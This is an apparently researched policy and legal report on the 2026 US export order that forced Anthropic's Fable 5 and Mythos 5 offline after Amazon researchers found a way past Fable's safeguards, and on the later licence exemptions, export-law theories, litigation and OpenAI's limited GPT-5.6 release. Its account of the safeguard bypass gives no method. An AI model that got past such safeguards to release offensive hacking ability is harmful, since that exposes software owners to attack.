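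The government knew the launch was coming. Its testers had helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and nobody objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither news report cites a document to support these claims.

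Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of the quarrel over the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about fifty more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable launched, and so before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

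### Thursday and Friday, 11 and 12 June

The report came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and on Thursday its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that he brought it up on a call arranged for another purpose, but a source quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

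On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request, which came around noon.

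Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, who urged him to withdraw the model. He argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk they feared. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic described less of a discussion, telling Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. The two sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal and did not get one, but disagree about how much warning and explanation Anthropic received.

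Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Fable was offline.

### The letter and the shutdown

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, and therefore covered the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

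The order was an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The second is the rule in the Export Administration Regulations on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either ground covers customers who only use a model remotely.

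Press reports conflict on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave none, while Reuters reported that he cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. Both reporters saw the letter. The most likely explanation is that he named the kind of danger the regulation requires without describing any fault in Fable. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

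Under the order's terms, Americans in the United States could have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute pointed out that customers register with an email address, not a passport, and can disguise their location with commercial software. Because the deemed export rules exempt permanent residents, Anthropic would also have needed to know users' immigration status. The order also covered every destination abroad so that, read literally, it barred an American from using Fable on a trip to France.

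Officials seem to have understood this. When Amodei told Lutnick that the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the model had to stay "locked down", perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law to do it. Lutnick's remark is reported second-hand, but it fits the sequence of events. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal, the June executive order gave them no power to require one, and an export order achieved it the same evening.

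### A grave flaw or a minor one

David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar but still advised the administration, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026). He wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos would have it. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He also argued that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, so it had to repair any weakness, large or small. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness".

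Anthropic said on 12 June that the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement, which made the finding sound somewhat milder than it was, but the later tests support its main claim.

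Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, provided the closest thing to an outside check when she read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

These arguments only partly address each other. Anthropic compared the bypass's output with what other models could produce. Sacks worried about what a hole in the filters might eventually let through, and no rival model had Mythos 5 behind its filters. Anthropic answered that the technique had stayed within the safety margin and reached none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. If so, Sacks was describing a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated. But testing one technique cannot rule out a worse one, and Anthropic itself expected that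 somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak one day.

The documents settle the terms of the order better than they settle its cause.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Commerce required a licence for all foreign use | Reporters saw copies of the letter |
| Amazon found a way past the safeguards | Both sides agree, and Anthropic and Moussouris read a report on it |
| The flaw was grave | Sacks's post, and an NSA check described by an anonymous official |
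| The flaw was minor | Anthropic's published test results and Moussouris's reading |
| Amodei refused to act | Sacks's post and anonymous officials; Anthropic's side says he had little time and no details |
| A group linked to China had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources who did not explain the evidence; Anthropic says the White House never raised it |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress another account in July, according to S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call", he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. His answer did not settle whether CAISI had examined the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

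### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June Politico reported that a deal was in preparation. The same day, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that his action seemed to be a significant new use of export powers and raised questions for the whole industry (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

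Lutnick eased the order in two steps.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person or destination; offline for all | Licence needed for any foreign person or destination; offline for all |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's | No change |
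| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed; back online on 1 July |

In a letter of 26 June, the commerce secretary allowed more than a hundred American companies and agencies, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). With this list, Anthropic no longer had to sort individual users by nationality, but the commerce secretary was now deciding which organisations could have the model. Under the June executive order, officials and a company were meant to choose partners by agreement, but here the choice appeared in an exemption from an export order.

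Lutnick did not mention Fable in that letter, so for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but not with Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. Clearing Mythos first made more sense for customers than for staff, because officials could know who the Mythos users were but had to rely on filters for a public model.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new filter. It blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old ones too, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the order, but Anthropic is the only source for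 that opinion.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a public post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models. His letter to the company, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, records what Anthropic had agreed to do:

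- look for security risks in the models and deal with them, without waiting to be told;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Frenkel and Swanson reported that Commerce also "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), found no criteria for bringing back the licence requirement, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

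The second commitment goes furthest because it requires Anthropic to work with officials on the release of models it had not yet built, while the June order covered only two named models. The wording does not require Anthropic to obtain the officials' consent, but after losing its best product for eighteen days, the company may be reluctant to release a model without their approval. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5.

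Anthropic added its own, more specific promises. It would give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them staff, warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks, since none had been agreed by 12 June. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure.

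### One decision, several functions

A security finding led to an export order, which ended a public release. A new safety filter, tested by the government's centre, then helped to restore the release. Lutnick's legal decision covered only exports, but in practice it also settled public release, because Anthropic could not obey him and keep serving Americans. Export control, security review and public release therefore worked as a single control in this episode, although they were not legally merged.

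The order had a more limited effect on cloud access. Fable also disappeared from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the order did not restrict who could rent their chips. The order's longer-lasting effect may be on identity checks. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. The unfinished cloud rule of 2024 would also have made providers identify foreign customers. A company that knows its users' nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would make export control and public release easier to separate.

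The ordinary licensing process played little part. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Lutnick instead restored access by exempting users and then withdrawing the requirement. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which is not required for "is-informed" letters. The Treasury and the White House had clearly taken part, but through phone calls and meetings rather than a procedure with deadlines and a right of appeal.

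### Was it a system?

The government restricted one company's models over an ability that other companies' models shared, which is the strongest sign that it was improvising. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and both remained on sale, though an American export order could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 anyway. If the flaws were the danger, removing Fable did little about them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills.

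An administration official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration first. Anthropic lent the first claim some support by calling Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the day Mythos 5 returned, which counts against the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic. But officials had not published the level or explained how to measure it. GPT-5.5 had already matched the April version of Mythos, so it mattered which version they meant. The executive order had called for a test that could resolve such questions, but the deadline for the test was still seven weeks away when Lutnick sent his letter.

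Officials also gave several reasons for the order, which called for different remedies. A better filter would solve the jailbreak problem, but if the government needed time to protect its own computers, Fable had to stay offline however good the filter was. The military-intelligence reason applied to particular foreign users, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. In a working system, officials would have told Anthropic which of these problems it had to solve.

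Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes the motive for the order harder to judge. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that his department had been right to drop Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it, given the administration's willingness to loosen other export controls. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power. Amodei had argued that month that officials should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

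This evidence suggests that the June order was improvised. Officials had worried about Mythos for weeks, and some had already considered export controls, but they acted within about a day of Amazon's warning and worked out the conditions for lifting the order afterwards. In September, when an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other companies could learn little from that answer about what the government would require of their models.

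The improvised order nevertheless gave officials leverage they could use again. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

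## Is using a model remotely an export?

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it relied on a reading of export law that no court has tested. Export law restricts what people send or reveal to foreigners, but Anthropic's customers received only the model's answers, never the model itself. If using a model remotely counts as an export, officials can control most commercial AI services by requiring a licence. If it doesn't, their export powers that June covered copies of a model, and perhaps some of its answers, but not the service most customers buy.

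According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the first commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, on military-intelligence users, and section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, the part of ECRA on interim controls.

### The two grounds in the letter

Section 744.22 applies if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military-intelligence services. Lutnick wrote in the letter that this risk existed for China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Freifeld's Reuters report. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives that finding some factual basis, because the models reportedly had strong hacking abilities. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

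The order's breadth is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Officials could answer that anyone can open an account from a false location, so a customer who appears to be in Canada may be working for Chinese intelligence. That argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had selected Mythos 5's users.

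Section 4817 gave Lutnick better support for acting by private letter, since it mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified as emerging through a process involving several agencies and public notice. In a letter of 18 June, which Representative Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process before treating two models as emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler said in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22, but it does not explain how BIS met the separate conditions in section 4817.

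Neither provision makes anything an export that wasn't one already. Both let BIS require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer, and Lutnick's letter covered the usual transactions. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists these as sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could therefore have argued that the letter did not affect its API customers because they received no model. That would have been a serious risk, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties and officials plainly wanted the models offline.

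Lutnick's second letter shows more clearly that he treated access and export as the same thing. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes two passages from it. In one, Lutnick permits trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and in the other he exempts them from the licence needed to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" it.

### Access as a release

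Suppose Claire, a Canadian software developer, uses Fable through the API from her home in Toronto. A month later she does the same work from a client's office in Boston, as a visitor rather than a permanent resident. Daniel, also Canadian, is an engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and he loads the model's weights onto the company's servers.

When Claire uses the model from Toronto, she sends questions to the United States and receives answers in Canada, but the model stays in the United States. When she uses it from Boston, the answers can stay in the country too. A licence requirement in that case would have to rest on the deemed export rule, which applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person.

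In 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed "visual inspection by foreign nationals" of American equipment among the ways to release technology. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) narrowed the definition of a release. Under the current text, *§ 734.15 Release*, an inspection counts only if it "reveals" technology or source code to the foreign person. Spoken and written exchanges of technology or source code also count. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing (Harvard Law Review).

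A visitor who walks past a closed machine in a factory therefore receives no technology, but one who studies its insides and learns how to build it may receive some. Claire is more like a customer who orders parts that the machine makes. She never sees Fable's weights, design or source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her exchange with the model as a release.

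Officials might cite the definition's second clause, under which someone who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or a decryption key, needs the same permission as for the release itself. Claire's API key works much like a password, but it only lets her use a service. It doesn't let her read source code, as the password to a folder of code would. The clause also applies only if there is a release.

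The deemed export rule's exclusion of object code is another difficulty for the government. A company can give Claire a copy of a compiled program in Boston without making a deemed export, so it would be odd if letting her send questions to a program she cannot copy or inspect counted as one. The exclusion does not help the company when Claire is in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. There the company has to argue that it sends her no program at all.

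BIS had accepted that argument in its cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The law firm also sees the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote use. The bill is weaker evidence, since members of Congress may support it merely to remove doubt, and the Senate had not passed it.

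### Copying a model through its answers

The government may have a better argument in distillation, in which a laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Foreigners can acquire some of a model's abilities this way without seeing inside it. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might therefore argue that access is equivalent to a release. Anthropic has helped make this case by often warning that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities through systematic questioning.

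The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though this is slow and difficult. BIS still excludes object code from the deemed export rule, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn access to a model into a release. The comparison isn't perfect, because BIS wrote the exclusion for object code into its regulations and has written nothing similar for model access. But distillation is also not enough to make the government's case. Claire's few hundred questions about a client's software would not reproduce Fable, and a laboratory that did copy it would end up with different weights and only some of its abilities. The risk of distillation more easily justifies limiting bulk use, or checking who is behind a busy account, than requiring a licence for every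 foreign user.

Some export lawyers side with the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, if officials believe that a jailbreak could give hacking abilities to foreigners, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical dispute later. This reasonably explains why officials hurried, but it assumes that there was a deemed export to stop, which is the point in dispute.

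If a court accepted the theory, the ruling would affect many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI services online to foreigners might need licences, as might companies whose foreign staff help run AI systems. Sellers of security software that finds flaws in programs would be especially exposed. The firm also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with these two models' offensive abilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. Under either reading, BIS would have to treat access as an export.

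### Answers as controlled technology

On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein raised a different theory, in which the model's answer can be the export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive an answer. The EAR defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable tells Claire how to build such an item, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and sending it to Toronto would be an export.

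Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. It argues mainly that the definition depends on what information is for, not on who or what produced it. A detailed design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Using plain questions and no jailbreaks, the testers got every model to produce information that was probably controlled in at least one category of military equipment. They did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate.

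Those tests concerned the State Department's rules on weapons, not the EAR. The theory would therefore split control over a model's answers between at least two departments, depending on whether the question was about a missile or a machine tool. This split would be closer to the arrangement of the 1980s than to a merger.

Just Security argues that the company that runs the model would be the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The company could face civil penalties even if a user had tricked the model with a jailbreak, because civil liability for export violations does not require intent. It would have to judge each answer within seconds, although experts can take hours to classify a single piece of technical information. It would also need to know each user's nationality and location, because the same answer might require no licence for a Canadian in Canada,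 be a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

Most answers would fall outside such a control. Under BIS's regulations, information that does not meet the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, so nobody would need a licence to help Claire fix a billing program. Officials worried about particular answers could ask a company to block them, which Anthropic's filters were already meant to do. Rozenshtein therefore thought a ban on all foreign access made sense under this theory only as a precaution in case the filters did not work.

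The letter gives the theory little support. Lutnick named the two models but did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items those answers might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it. A ban on access would therefore restrict "potential access" to controlled information, which makes the 2016 rule relevant again.

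The theory may matter more inside the laboratories. Engineers often use models before the company has added safeguards, so Daniel might get an answer containing controlled information that Fable would refuse to give Claire. Just Security notes that universities and defence companies already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, records of who used what, and regular audits. An AI laboratory could do the same without excluding its foreign staff.

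### The weights as the controlled item

The weights fit export law best, since a foreign government that obtained a copy could run the model without any filters. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein agree that the weights are probably "technology" in the legal sense. If so, Anthropic makes a deemed export to Canada when it lets Daniel handle the weights, and BIS can require a licence.

But weights are arguably like object code, because machines use them and people cannot read them. If a court classed them as object code, the deemed export rule would not cover Daniel either. BIS instead treated weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, placing them in category 4E091. The E marks technology, while software categories have a D. However, BIS exempted most employees from that control, and Lutnick made no such exemption.

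Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick controlled "models" rather than weights, apparently for the first time. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind. Under that definition, technology must be required for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

BIS could have used a public rule to control the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this unlikely because the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, although the category for weights was still in the regulations, unenforced. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary listing for items BIS has not yet permanently classified. BIS could have used such a listing to tell every developer which abilities concerned it. But a listing only determines which items need a licence, and does not make remote use an export.

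The table shows what each theory would mean for Claire and Daniel, assuming BIS requires a licence for every foreign person, as it did in June.

| Person | If access is an export | If some answers are controlled | If only the weights are controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire in Toronto, using the API | Licence needed | Licence needed for those answers | No licence needed |
| Claire in Boston, using the API | Licence needed | Licence needed for those answers | No licence needed |
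| Daniel in San Francisco, handling weights | Licence needed | Licence needed for those answers | Licence needed |

Only the theory in the first column lets BIS shut down a public service as it did in June. A control on answers would encourage companies to build better filters. A control on weights would not restrict customers. It would mostly restrict the laboratories' own engineers, including, as Rozenshtein observed, some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

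### Publication and sanctions law

Even if remote access were an export, a company might claim the exemption for published software in section 734.7 of the EAR, which Harvard Law Review calls "a plausible out" for Anthropic. That defence looks weak for the Fable service, because Anthropic's customers could use Fable but had no copy to pass on. The exemption could hardly apply to Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

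The argument does expose a tension in the government's position. If giving someone access to Fable means releasing the model to that person, then offering access to anyone who signs up begins to look like publishing it. Officials would have to argue that a customer receives enough of the model for the access to count as an export, but not enough for it to count as publication. Opening a model to everyone also doesn't publish its answers, since each goes to one user in reply to one question. Just Security adds that a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody had published.

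The Treasury's sanctions powers cover remote services more clearly than the export rules do. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can restrict many kinds of transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses this authority to ban certain cloud-based services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, it probably would not have supported the June order. The Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology was meant for imports, and it requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries.

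The emergency statute also includes the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the statute to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Lawyers could argue that Fable and its answers are informational materials. But the Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request, so they may not qualify. Lutnick relied on ECRA, which has no such exemption, so this argument would matter mainly if the government turned to sanctions law instead.

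### Free speech

The encryption cases of the 1990s left source code with some First Amendment protection, at least in the federal circuit that decided Junger's case. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the amendment probably also protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with its help, but probably not the model's weights. They warn against relying heavily on Bernstein's case, partly because it concerned software used directly in academic research.

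The stronger free-speech objection to the June order concerns its procedure. Mark and Scher would treat a limit on API access as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing system that affects speech but can be lawful with adequate safeguards. Lutnick's restriction lacked the safeguards that the Bernstein panel looked for in 1999. It had no time limit, he published no criteria for lifting it, and ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A court that would otherwise strike down a restriction might therefore uphold it if the procedure were better.

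Mark and Scher also expect officials would need a new statute before they could require approval for AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Deciding which foreigners may use American AI would probably qualify as such a power, and ECRA does not mention remote access to a model.

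### What the courts have decided

The one known lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. This customer had a problem like Claire's because some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "existential" because it could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

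According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the emergency statute and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also claimed that Fable was informational material. The Administrative Procedure Act is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, but ECRA excludes most such challenges. Legion might first have had to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers or had violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that officials misread a regulation.

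The case never got that far. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. Its lawyers might have argued that the dispute wasn't over, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of Lutnick's 30 June letter also came from one side of the dispute.

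Members of Congress were still asking about the rules in August, when the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) gave the administration thirty days to describe the public process and standards it used to restrict a model's release, its export or foreigners' access to it.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims in its separate lawsuit against the Pentagon (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public, that they had denied it a fair procedure before acting, and that the label violated the supply chain statute.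 The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three actions. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Lin did not consider export law, so her ruling does not settle whether Claire receives an export. But a company that received another letter like Lutnick's could use her reasoning. Under the test she applied, the company would have to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's action. The government would then have to prove that it would have acted anyway. Hegseth's public celebration of the June order would help the company with the first step. The government could support its case with Amazon's report and the NSA's earlier worries about hacking, neither of which concerned Anthropic's opinions. It could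 also claim more urgency than the Pentagon had, because officials believed someone had found a way past the safeguards of a model already in public use.

In *Judge*, an Associated Press report published the next day, Huamani (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling. The government had already appealed in April against a preliminary injunction that Lin granted in March. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the federal appeals court in Washington decides a narrower case, Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's use of a different supply chain rule. That case was still pending at the end of August.

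## July to December 2026: releases under an unpublished framework

OpenAI released its frontier model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but agreed to start with the partners when officials asked. In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for, but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google have both said they put later models through government testing.

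### GPT-5.6

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

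OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open whether officials could remove a partner from the list. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, reporting that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers. OpenAI named none of them. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that the partners reached the GPT-5.6 models through Amazon's cloud service, so the limits on the release also determined who could use the models in the cloud.

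OpenAI's own rules would have allowed a wider launch. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves the label "Critical" for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on well-protected targets without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI said it released the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities. But Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post and blamed the government's request for it, which suggests the company would not have chosen the delay.

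The wait lasted thirteen days. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model, although the June order does not mention CAISI. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer the centre's questions. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the talks. Altman told reporters that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks, according to The Next Web (2026), but it is not clear what they were.

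On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the official was describing the law, which let OpenAI launch whenever it liked, while the source was describing what OpenAI had been waiting for. Neither account covers what officials would have done if the company had gone ahead on 26 June, and the report of a "green light" comes from one anonymous source. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill on AI, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight" in how the administration was deciding, company by company, who got the newest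 models.

### The August framework

OpenAI had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a temporary step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The June order set a 1 August deadline for that process, and on 3 August an official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part.

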